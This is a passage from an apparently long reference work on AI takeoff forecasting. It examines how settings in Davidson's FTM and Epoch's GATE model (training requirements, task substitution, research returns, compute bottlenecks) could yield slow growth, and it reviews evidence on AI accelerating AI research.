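Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effects on the world grow over the same period. *Takeoff speeds report* describes how either could be faster. Impact takeoff would be slow despite a fast capabilities takeoff if regulation and safety concerns kept capable AI out of the economy and eased only over many decades. Impact could grow faster than capability if organisations' delays in adopting AI shortened as it became more advanced. Davidson thinks impact takeoff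 is probably more important, but he trusts his framework more on capabilities because forecasting impact requires further assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and the work of integrating AI.

Davidson's own view of impact is closer to the slow-diffusion view than his model's output suggests. In the January post, he expects about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. But if developers succeed in making AI do what people intend, he expects about ten years between deployment in 20% of economic tasks and deployment in more than 95%. He expects deployment to take this long because computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect growth, workers and organisations will resist being replaced, and people will be cautious about handing decisions to machines. He also says deployment could be faster, since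 AI companies might hold back their systems until they are superhuman and then deploy them very quickly, and such systems might be good at persuading regulators to allow them.

Ten years is still too fast for the adoption target, unless deployment starts very late. If AI did 20% of tasks as soon as it could and 95% ten years later, it would pass 50% within the decade, sooner than the target's 20-year lag allows. But this disagreement is smaller than the one between three years and several decades, and it is about adoption, which the FTM does not simulate.

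The missing lag between developing and deploying AI affects the model's GDP figures most. In Davidson's median results, world output doubles about every 21 years when full automation is ten years away, every 8.4 years when it is five years away, and every 2.4 years when it is two years away. Growth of 5% a year doubles output in about 14 years, so the median path exceeds the 5% growth ceiling between ten and five years before full automation. Davidson notes that the missing lags strongly suggest these growth rates are too high. The rates aren't evidence against slow diffusion, because AI in the model starts doing economic work as soon as it is capable and there is enough computing power to run it.

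Missing lags could also distort the capability results. Davidson argues that three things are hard to combine: AI that falls short of full automation but adds tens of trillions of dollars a year to output, a training requirement that is not extremely large, and decades between that AI and full automation. He reasons that such large gains would attract enough investment, and speed up research enough, to bring full automation within about ten years. The argument is convincing if AI actually produces the gains. If organisations adopt it slowly, the money arrives later, and investors may be less willing to pay for the next training run. In the FTM, though, "wake up" depends on what AI could readily automate, so weak sales can't delay it.

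Davidson accepts that slower deployment would slow the capabilities takeoff somewhat. He doesn't expect long deployment delays in AI research or chip production, where there are fewer regulations than in consumer markets and no distrustful customers to win over. If he is right, a realistic delay would hold back GDP far more than it held back AI.

The website's "hardware adoption delay" setting applies only to the production of chips. Its best-guess value is one year, and its conservative value is 2.5 years. Raising it slows the growth of computing power and so postpones when AI can do a given task, but firms in the model still hand the task over as soon as AI can do it.

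## Slow settings in Epoch's GATE model

GATE models the path from compute to automation much as the FTM does. But the FTM lets the user set slower growth in AI spending directly, while GATE calculates how much the economy invests. To get a slow run from GATE, the user has to make AI investment more expensive or less rewarding and see whether spending falls.

### From investment to output

GATE divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, computer chips, hardware research and software research. The last three increase effective compute. Better software immediately makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware improves only chips bought later. About 30% of chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

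In GATE, research has diminishing returns, and software and hardware efficiency each have a ceiling. At the start of 2025, software efficiency in the model grows by 70% a year and hardware efficiency by 27.5%. Once software efficiency is halfway to its ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, a given research effort produces half the growth it would without a ceiling.

The economy can use effective compute to train AI or to run it. Training accumulates in a single run, which stands at 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025. GATE also lets AI think for longer about hard tasks, which by default makes up for about 2.5 OOMs of missing training. *GATE* converts the total into the automatable share with a simple rule, its equation 13:

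automatable share = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log B) ÷ (log T − log B)

C is the effective compute in the training run, including the allowance for longer thinking. T is the training requirement, B is the level at which automation starts to rise, and s is the share of tasks that machines can already do, which is 10% in GATE. The automatable share stays at 10% until C reaches B, then rises by the same number of percentage points with each OOM until it reaches 100% at T. By default B is about 10^30.6 and T is 10^36.5, so the share rises by about 15 points per OOM over about six OOMs. In the FTM, by contrast, later OOMs unlock more tasks than earlier ones.

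The rest of the compute runs AI workers. Replacing one person for a year takes at least 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest, a figure that comes from an estimate of the computing power of the human brain. AI workers and people on the same task simply add up. The production function, equation 28 in the paper, then combines the tasks. With the default settings it amounts to:

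output = A × (labour composite)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

labour composite = (average over all tasks of (workers on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

"Workers" here means people and AI together. Because ρ is negative, a task with very many workers adds almost nothing to the average, so the tasks with few workers largely determine the result.

GATE holds A, the level of all technology other than AI, constant, although such technology accounts for much of today's growth. Comparing a run with the 5% growth ceiling therefore requires first subtracting from the ceiling the growth that would have happened without AI. If that is about 3% a year, AI can add roughly two percentage points.

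### A planner who knows what is coming

By default, the planner who makes GATE's decisions knows from the start how much compute each further task will take and that AI will eventually be able to do all of them.

This foresight speeds up automation. The planner pays for chips and research long before AI earns much, because full automation will repay the cost many times over. By default, about a fifth of world output goes to AI immediately, which Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* lists among the model's unrealistic predictions. The model leaves out the doubts that real investors can have about the payoff and the training runs that competing laboratories duplicate.

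The planner doesn't delay adoption either. AI takes over a task as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost of the compute. That cost can keep AI out of a task for a while, because AI that can only do the task by thinking for a very long time may need up to 100,000 times as much compute as it would after more training. But 2.5 more OOMs of training remove the need for that extra compute, and at half an OOM a year, that much training would take five years. None of GATE's equations would sustain a decades-long gap between the automatable share and the adopted share.

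The economist Ben Golub partly defends the planner in a review of the model that Epoch AI published. If markets are complete enough, a planner makes the same choices as a competitive market, except where the benefits of research spill over to others. The planner is therefore a standard simplification, but it fits the slow-diffusion view poorly because it never has to work out how to use a new technology.

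A user can make the planner less willing to give up consumption today for future gains. One way is to raise the discount rate. At the default of 5% a year, a benefit thirty years away counts for about a quarter as much as the same benefit now. At 7%, the highest rate allowed, it counts for about an eighth. Raising relative risk aversion also works, because it lowers the value of an extra dollar to people who are already rich. By default, an extra dollar is worth a little over a third as much to someone whose consumption is twice as high. At the highest setting, it is worth one sixty-fourth as much, so the planner has much less reason to sacrifice for a far richer future.

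Adjustment costs, which reflect the time it takes to build chip factories, slow the planner down more directly. If the economy adds chips at a yearly rate equal to its existing stock, each chip costs about ten times as much as in a slow expansion under the default settings, and more than 150 times as much under the slowest ones. This limits sudden jumps, but an economy can avoid most of the adjustment costs by expanding its stock steadily over several decades.

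### The settings and their ranges

The table lists the settings that matter most for a slow run, except the returns to research, which belong with AI's feedback into AI research.

| Setting | Default | Permitted range | Slower direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Higher |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Higher for a longer transition, lower for a later start |
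| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | More negative |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10^4 times the 2025 level | 100 to 10^12 times | Lower |
| Ceiling on hardware efficiency | 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar | 10^21 to 10^25 | Lower |
| Heat limit on all computing | 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year | 8.6 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41 | Lower |
| Steepness of adjustment costs for chips | 4 | 3 to 5 | Higher |
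| Adjustment time for chips | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Longer |
| Discount rate | 5% a year | 3% to 7% | Higher |
| Relative risk aversion | 1.45 | 1 to 6 | Higher |
| Weight of land and natural resources in output | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | Higher |

The paper gives two defaults for the ceiling on software efficiency, 10^4 and 10^5, and two for the gap fraction, 0.55 and 0.52. Epoch AI's current documentation uses 10^4 and 0.55. Epoch AI has also changed the range for the software ceiling, which was 50 to 10^8 in the paper. The paper also gives two values for the lowest heat limit, 8.6 × 10^34 and 8 × 10^34, but the difference is too small to matter.

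The heat limit exists because computing turns energy into heat, and the Earth can shed only so much heat without warming. The default limit is based on very efficient chips that together use 1% of the energy the planet radiates each year. The lowest value is based on much less efficient chips that together use about as much energy as the whole world uses today.

According to Epoch AI, the training requirement, the gap fraction and the returns to research matter more than any other settings. The gap fraction is the share of the distance between the largest training run of early 2025 and the training requirement over which the transition takes place. With the default requirement, the distance is 10.8 OOMs, and 55% of that is about six OOMs. A higher fraction spreads automation over more OOMs but also makes it begin sooner. Benzell and Fradkin, two economists who reviewed GATE, found the results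 quite sensitive to this setting. In a 2025 podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they lowered the fraction to 0.4, and the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. They were suspicious that a number nobody knows had so much influence.

With the highest requirement and the highest fraction, the gap is about 12 OOMs, 1.5 times Davidson's highest plausible value. If effective compute grew by 0.4 OOMs a year, as in the 20-year FTM calculation, crossing the gap would take about 30 years, which is slow enough for most purposes. But a GATE user can't set that growth rate, because it depends on how much the planner invests.

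### Epoch's own runs

*AI and explosive growth redux*, by two of GATE's developers (Potlogea and Ho, June 2025), reports that in the model's main runs, the default settings make world output grow by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure far too aggressive to be plausible, so they looked for forces that might slow the model down.

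They added three, all of which are off by default:

- The R&D wedge makes the planner underestimate what research achieves. It represents companies that invest too little because others share the benefits of their discoveries. Potlogea and Ho set it to 10, in a range from 2 to 20.
- Investor uncertainty takes away some of the planner's foresight. In their run, the planner believes there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and learns the truth only when AI passes that point.
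- The third addition stops people from changing tasks. When AI takes over someone's task, that person stays there and cannot help with the work AI is still unable to do.

With all three switched on, output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho compare the 12% with the peak growth rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. The 12% excludes growth from other technology and is already more than twice the 5% ceiling.

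The run leaves the training requirement, the gap fraction and ρ at their defaults, so it is far from the slowest that GATE allows. The announcement of *GATE* reports that even with conservative assumptions, such as modest returns to research, the economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. It puts growth during automation at two to twenty times the recent average of about 3% a year. The low end, about 6%, narrowly misses the target.

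### How strong the bottleneck can be

The production function shows how much output can rise before AI is able to do everything. The arithmetic here is this reference's own, not Epoch AI's. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share f of all tasks. Since ρ is negative, those tasks drop out of the average, and only the remaining 1 − f count. If people cannot move, each remaining task has as many workers as before, and the labour composite rises by a factor of

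(1 − f)^(1/ρ)

If people can move, the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as many workers, and the factor becomes

(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

With capital fixed, output rises by this factor to the power 0.65.

Both formulas agree with published examples. Epoch AI calculates that with ρ at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of tasks multiplies the total by 2.25, which is the result without movement. Davidson's example, in which AI takes over half of all tasks and raises output up to eightfold, follows from the formula with movement. (His example leaves capital out, so it has no power of 0.65.)

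The table gives the highest output that AI can bring about, as a multiple of output without any automation.

| Share of tasks AI can do | ρ = −0.65, people move | ρ = −0.65, people cannot move | ρ = −5, people move | ρ = −5, people cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 100 | 36 | 1.8 |

When machines do 30% of tasks, the possible gain is about 80% on the default settings and about 5% with the strongest bottleneck. GATE starts with machines doing 10% of tasks, so some of this gain has already happened. Going from 10% to 30% adds about 50% on the default settings and about 3% with the strongest bottleneck.

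Under the growth ceiling, AI can add nearly 50% to output by 2045. On the default settings, AI reaches that limit once it can do between 20% and 30% of tasks. On the settings in the last column, it reaches the limit at about 95%. These figures hold capital fixed, but richer economies build more capital. If capital grows in proportion to output, the last column's figure falls only to about 85%.

Lowering ρ slows growth much less if people can still move between tasks. With ρ at −5 and free movement, raising the share of tasks automated from 10% to 50% can still increase output by nearly 60%. If that takes five years, growth is close to 10% a year. This may be why Potlogea and Ho found that much stronger bottlenecks between tasks typically don't prevent a large acceleration in the first five years.

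The pace of automation matters as well. Differentiating the formula for output gives:

growth from automation = k × (yearly rise in f) ÷ (1 − f)

Here k is 1.65 on the default settings and 1 if people cannot move. If ρ is −5, k is 0.78 when people can move and 0.13 when they cannot. The 12% growth that Potlogea and Ho report at 40% automation would require f to rise by about seven percentage points a year if capital stayed constant, and somewhat less if it was also growing. In the slow case of a 12-OOM gap and 0.4 OOMs a year, f rises by about three points a year. With the default ρ, automation then adds about 7% a year to output when AI can do 30% of tasks and people can move, which is still above the growth ceiling. If people can't move, it adds about 4%. A very gradual rise in AI's abilities therefore isn't enough without a stronger bottleneck.

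The strongest bottleneck setting, a ρ of −5, is hard to defend. The default ρ comes from estimates of how easily capital and labour substitute for each other in the US economy, and the lowest estimate that *GATE* uses corresponds to a ρ of about −1.2. But those estimates concern capital and labour as a whole, and nobody has measured how easily all the tasks in the economy substitute for one another. Benzell and Fradkin recommend values that make tasks close complements, arguing that most pairs of tasks may be fairly good substitutes but the few that aren't will hold the economy back.

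The assumption that nobody ever changes tasks is harder to defend. It may be roughly right for a few years, since a lawyer can't quickly become an electrician. But over several decades, older workers retire and young people choose jobs that AI cannot do. *GATE* calls this case "extremely conservative" and offers no intermediate one.

Giving land and raw materials a weight in output also slows growth. The default weight is zero. At the maximum of 0.3, the exponent on the labour composite falls from 0.65 to 0.35, and the possible gain at 30% automation falls from 80% to about 37%. Unlike ρ, this setting still slows growth after AI can do everything, because the economy can't produce more land. GATE's formula keeps land's weight fixed however scarce land becomes. Benzell and Fradkin would instead make land a complement to everything else, so that it becomes a tighter limit as other things grow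 more plentiful.

The task bottleneck, on the other hand, disappears as f approaches 1. In the last column of the table, output is only 1.8 times its original level when AI can do 99% of tasks, but output has no limit when AI can do 100%. A user can avoid this by making some tasks permanently impossible to automate. The investor uncertainty addition allows this because it always sets AI's true limit to the highest one the planner considers possible, so AI stops at 80% if the planner is certain it will. With the default ρ and free movement, output could still rise to 14 times its original level. Epoch AI notes that results up to the limit are generally similar as long as the limit is high enough. Limiting AI's abilities would also break the rule that the slow result must not come from a cap on them.

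### The slowest corner

A user can also try to prevent full automation by combining the highest training requirement with the lowest ceilings. In the paper's ranges, the lowest heat limit allows 8.6 × 10^34 operations a year, and the lowest software ceiling makes each one as effective as 50 operations in 2025. Together, they allow about 4 × 10^36 effective FLOP a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^41 effective FLOP would take more than 20,000 years, even if all the world's computers did nothing else.

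This calculation, which is also this reference's own, leaves out the allowance for longer thinking. By default, that allowance reduces the training needed for full automation by a factor of about 316, to roughly 3 × 10^38, and the run then takes about 74 years. It takes about 4,000 years only with the least favourable settings for longer thinking. The newer minimum of 100 for the software ceiling would halve all these times.

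Other features of GATE lengthen these times. Usable compute approaches the heat limit gradually, so a stock of chips that could reach the limit delivers only half of it. With the lowest ceiling on hardware efficiency, that stock would be worth about $86 trillion. Replacing the 30% that wears out each year would cost about $26 trillion, or nearly a quarter of world output in 2024, before any adjustment costs. So 74 years is a minimum, and twice that is more realistic.

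Yet most of the automation happens much earlier, because equation 13 measures progress in orders of magnitude. If the world puts one year's worth of this maximum compute into training, or a tenth of it each year for ten years, AI can do about 73% of tasks with a gap fraction of 0.4 and about 86% with 0.8, given the default allowance for longer thinking. The low ceilings delay automation of the last tasks for generations but do little to delay the rest once the economy has built the computers.

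The planner might not build them, however. If ρ is −5 and people can't move between tasks, AI that does 86% of tasks raises output by less than a third while capital is fixed. The largest gain comes from full automation, and at the default discount rate a benefit 74 years away is worth only about 3% as much as the same benefit today. The planner would presumably invest much less, so AI's abilities would also improve slowly. In that case, growth would stay low because AI was not worth developing, and there would be little AI capability for organisations to leave unused.

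It is not clear that anyone has published a run with this combination of settings. Benzell and Fradkin entered the most pessimistic values the website allowed and still got growth of about 10% in 2030. They discuss the training requirement and the gap fraction. Growth that fast would be very difficult to get with ρ at −5 and no movement between tasks, because with fixed capital, going from 10% to 90% automation raises output by only about a third in total. They probably left one or both of ρ and movement between tasks at the default. Their complaint that the model should allow for a future without a takeoff is fair for the settings they discuss, but it may not hold for GATE's full range of settings.

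Settings chosen to produce a slow run can also cause problems for the software that solves the model. GATE has no exact solution, so a program starts with a guess at the planner's decisions for each year and improves it step by step, a method called gradient descent. It plans for 80 years and simulates about 160. *GATE* advises particular caution with ρ, relative risk aversion and the FLOP gap. A very negative ρ can make the results numerically unstable, very high risk aversion can prevent the program from finding a solution, and an excessively wide FLOP gap can make automation stagnate.

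The recommended ranges are supposed to avoid these problems, but the slow run uses values at the edge of several ranges at once. Epoch AI warns that predictions become unreliable for certain values but doesn't list them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes GATE as a model with over forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method, which the optional additions can make especially unstable, including the one that stops people from changing tasks. GATE checks its answer against the result of a simpler set of decisions. This can expose a bad solution, but passing the check doesn't guarantee a good one.

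The program represents all tasks by only 100 points when it adds up output, which matters in this corner. With ρ at −5 and no movement, almost all the important change happens between 99% and 100% automation, where the limit on output goes from 1.8 times the original level to no limit. The program covers that change in a single step. A user who found a slow run here would need to rerun it with more points before trusting the date at which growth takes off.

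### Adding brakes until the model agrees

Potlogea and Ho object more generally to this kind of search. They write that the more bottlenecks they add to moderate the model's predictions, the more they have to ask whether they are forcing it to produce the outcome they want. They kept the three additions optional for this reason.

The objection applies fully to anyone who starts from the slow forecast and chooses settings to match it. A run with ρ at −5, no movement between tasks, the highest training requirement and the lowest ceilings fits the growth target because the user chose each value for its effect on growth, so the run is no evidence that growth will be slow. It can show that, on GATE's assumptions, someone would have to believe several unlikely things together to expect slow growth.

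But leaving out a bottleneck is also a choice. If there is good evidence for a bottleneck from outside the model, a modeller should include it whether or not the result looks more reasonable. The time that factories and offices took to reorganise around earlier technologies is evidence of this kind. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that sceptics have criticised GATE for leaving out the diffusion of technology through the economy, and that the model also leaves out the robots needed for manual work.

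Most outside criticism of GATE concerns features that no setting can change. Benzell and Fradkin object that it uses one ρ for every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. In practice, some tasks can easily replace each other and others are useless alone. Golub, in his review for Epoch AI, objects that ρ never changes. He expects the relationship between people and AI to shift as AI improves. Systems that now do routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. He thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ varied over time or across the economy. A user can run the model with different values of ρ, but ρ stays fixed within each run.

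GATE assumes that AI with enough compute can replace people at any task, including physical work, without new equipment. Benzell and Fradkin point out that full automation would mean replacing most of today's machinery with completely different machines, a change they compare to the slow switch to electric cars. Raising the training requirement delays the automation of physical work, but it delays the automation of office work just as much. Benzell and Fradkin would also like a setting for regulation, such as occupational licensing or safety checks, that changes how quickly compute turns into automation.

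Benzell's main request is for a simpler change, which would let him set the share of output that the economy saves and invests instead of leaving it to the planner. He had suggested this to one of GATE's developers a year earlier. The change would help users who want a slow run more than most of the existing settings do, because they could hold investment near its present level and see how quickly automation proceeds. They could also express a doubt about investors directly, instead of adjusting the settings for heat limits or consumers' preferences.

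The reviewers still see merit in the project. Golub calls GATE "an impressive achievement" and would like to see it in an economics journal. Fradkin values it as a bridge between technologists and economists. Both economists on the podcast put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimates.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks it is too slow. On the website, even the 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He thinks GATE effectively leaves out AI that works faster or better than humans, and so does not capture how much such AI could accelerate research and chip factory construction. He suspected that he could not make up for this by changing the settings, but he was unsure, partly because one of his simulations never finished.

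Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence. They find it hard to justify near-certainty that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible. That seems right as a warning against extreme confidence, but the two kinds of omission need not cancel out. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with how quickly AI's abilities improve, while the missing diffusion concerns what organisations do with them. A model could underestimate the speed of the first process and greatly overestimate the speed of the second.

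## Weakening the feedback from AI to AI research

AI that helps with AI research can shorten a takeoff without any hospital, law firm or factory adopting it, because the companies that build AI can use it on their own research. A user who wants a model to produce a slow takeoff therefore usually has to weaken this feedback.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about adoption and doesn't depend on weak feedback. But strong feedback would make their 50-year prediction about jobs much harder to defend.

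### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

*GATE* describes software progress with one equation:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, I is the research input, and θ sets the overall pace. λ measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, partly because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. φ measures fishing out, the tendency of each gain to make the next one harder.

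Now suppose that I rises in step with S. This is roughly what would happen if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Writing I as c × S gives:

growth rate of S = θ × c^λ × S^(λ − φ)

Software progress accelerates only when λ/φ is above 1, because each doubling of S takes 2^(φ − λ) times as long as the one before.

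For research labour, *GATE* takes a λ of about 0.4 from data on the chess program Stockfish, and a ratio λ/φ of about 1.25 from several fields, including computer vision. Together they imply a φ of 0.32. But the research input in GATE is money. Epoch AI assumes that 10% more money brings only about 3.5% more research labour, which lowers λ to 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 and the ratio to 0.44. (One table in the paper gives 0.0625 as the default λ, outside the range printed beside it. It has probably swapped the default with the bottom of the range, because the paper's calculation of θ uses 0.14.)

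The last column of the table shows how long software would take to become 10,000 times as efficient, starting from GATE's growth rate of 70% a year and with no ceiling. These times were calculated for this reference.

| Setting | λ/φ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour (0.4 and 0.32) | 1.25 | About 5% quicker | 9 years |
| Break-even | 1 | The same | 13 years |
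| Research money (0.14 and 0.32) | 0.44 | About 13% slower | 34 years |
| Research money, with φ at the top of its range (0.14 and 1) | 0.14 | About 80% slower | Over 4,000 years |

Progress doesn't explode overnight when the ratio is slightly above 1, or stop when it is slightly below. A slow run requires a ratio well below 1, such as GATE's default for money.

But that default fits the past badly. With a λ of 0.14 and a φ of 0.32, software can keep growing at 70% a year only if research spending grows about fivefold every year. At that rate, GATE's figure of $5 billion for 2025 implies that the world spent less than $1,000 on AI software research in 2015. Either fishing out is weaker than this setting implies, or something other than money for researchers also drove progress. Computing power for experiments is the obvious candidate.

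GATE's ceiling on software efficiency can also stop acceleration, even when λ/φ is 1.25. With the default ceiling of 10,000 times the 2025 level, growth slows from the start, because over the first doubling of efficiency the ceiling lowers the growth rate by about 7.5% while the feedback raises it by less than 6%. At that ratio, growth can accelerate only if the ceiling is above roughly 270,000 times the 2025 level. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the ceiling highly speculative, so a user can defend a low ceiling only as a guess.

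### Why GATE has no software-only explosion

Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more hardware. According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE can't produce this in the form people usually imagine. A user can make software efficiency rise by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy also grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

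The reason is that the input to research in GATE is spending. A company in the model can't assign a million copies of its own AI to research. Better AI helps research only by making the economy richer or by giving the planner a reason to spend more of the economy's output on research. To improve by two orders of magnitude in a year, software would have to progress about 6.6 times as fast as in 2025. With a λ of 0.14, that would take about 700,000 times as much spending, or roughly 30 times present world output, even if further improvements didn't get harder to find.

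If the user raises λ to 0.4, spending has to rise only about 110-fold at first. But fishing out and the default ceiling would push the required spending above present world output by the time software had improved 100-fold. Rapid growth in GATE comes mostly from building chips and automating tasks, so weakening the returns to software research slows it less than a user might hope.

In the FTM, AI's work adds directly to research, so the returns to software research matter more. Davidson's best guess for these returns is 1.25, above the break-even value of 1. Setting them below 1 stops software progress from accelerating on its own, though AI can still speed up hardware research and the growth of spending.

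### Experiments need computing power

Researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models. If the stock of chips is fixed, a company with a million AI researchers may find most of them waiting for experiments to run. Neither λ nor φ represents this separately. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation where Davidson now works, uses a formula that does:

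pace of software progress = [½ × (compute)^ρ + ½ × (research labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute and labour both equal 1 today. This ρ measures how far research labour can replace compute, so it can differ from the ρ for tasks in the whole economy. If this ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. The ceilings in the last column below are Forethought's, and the other figures follow from its formula.

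| ρ in AI research | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit software progress to six times its present pace. Forethought thinks a limit below ten is implausible and that ρ in AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It gives several reasons:

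- Long-run estimates are closer to 0 than short-run ones, perhaps because people eventually find methods that suit the new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking AI could find them quickly.
- The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and an explosion would change it by several OOMs.
- They measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers, asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best, gave a median answer of six times.
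- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.

The ratio λ/φ depends heavily on whether those lower-compute experiments are as informative as the old ones. If ρ is 0 and only labour rises in step with software, the equal weights in the formula cut λ/φ from 1.25 to about 0.63, and acceleration stops. If the number of useful experiments rises as well, the ratio goes back to 1.25. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of those. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though such experiments became scarcer, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. That is a good argument against a strict limit, but weaker evidence that small experiments will be enough for improvements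 far beyond today's.

Direct measurement hasn't settled how easily research labour and compute replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of the formula they fitted gave different results.

Even a strong compute bottleneck allows a burst of fast progress. At a ρ of −0.5, unlimited research labour makes software improve four times as fast, or by about 1.2 OOMs a year from GATE's starting rate. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. If φ is 0.32 and the stock of chips doesn't grow, the pace returns to today's after about six doublings, a gain of nearly two OOMs. At a ρ of −0.2, the burst lasts for nearly five OOMs, enough to cross Davidson's best-guess gap of four. A user who wants a takeoff that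 lasts decades therefore needs a ρ nearer −0.5 and a wide gap.

Forethought's estimates allow for weak feedback. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. Those estimates assume that AI has fully automated AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought identifies the time needed to train each new generation of AI, possibly months, as another obstacle, but expects that developers could find ways around it.

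### What has happened inside one laboratory

The best evidence on the strength of the feedback comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

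Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

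If overall progress has doubled, research must have more than doubled in speed. For example, if software previously supplied half of the growth in effective compute, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software is improving two to three times as fast as before. If, as she assumes, experiments and labour matter about equally, research labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Accounting for "fishing out", the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find, raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

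In the table of paces, ten times the labour makes software progress 1.8 times as fast at a ρ of −1 and 3.2 times as fast at a ρ of 0. Cotra's range of two to three covers most of that interval. Her figure of ten also relies on a ρ of 0, so it can't independently test that value. The speed-ups seen so far are some evidence against a ρ as low as −1, but they do little to distinguish −0.5 from −0.1. The settings give very different results only once AI has multiplied research labour by hundreds or thousands.

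METR's result doesn't determine λ/φ either, because a large increase in research labour raises the pace for a while even when the ratio is below 1. As Cotra points out, labour then has to keep growing faster than before just to maintain the new pace, because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Several more years of data would show whether the pace keeps rising or falls back.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

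The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built a model around this feedback. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a version that forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at nearly every cognitive task. This version's forecast for full automation of coding is three to five years later than the previous model's, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups to research before that point.

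One key input is the effective compute needed to automate coding. The modellers first set it from METR's "time horizons", which measure AI's coding ability by how long the tasks it can do take people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found it unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation, so they added two other ways to set the input. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles and extrapolate. With each doubling, a speed-up of 1.5 would go to 2, then 3, then 5. Another important quantity is "research taste", AI's judgement about which research is worth doing.

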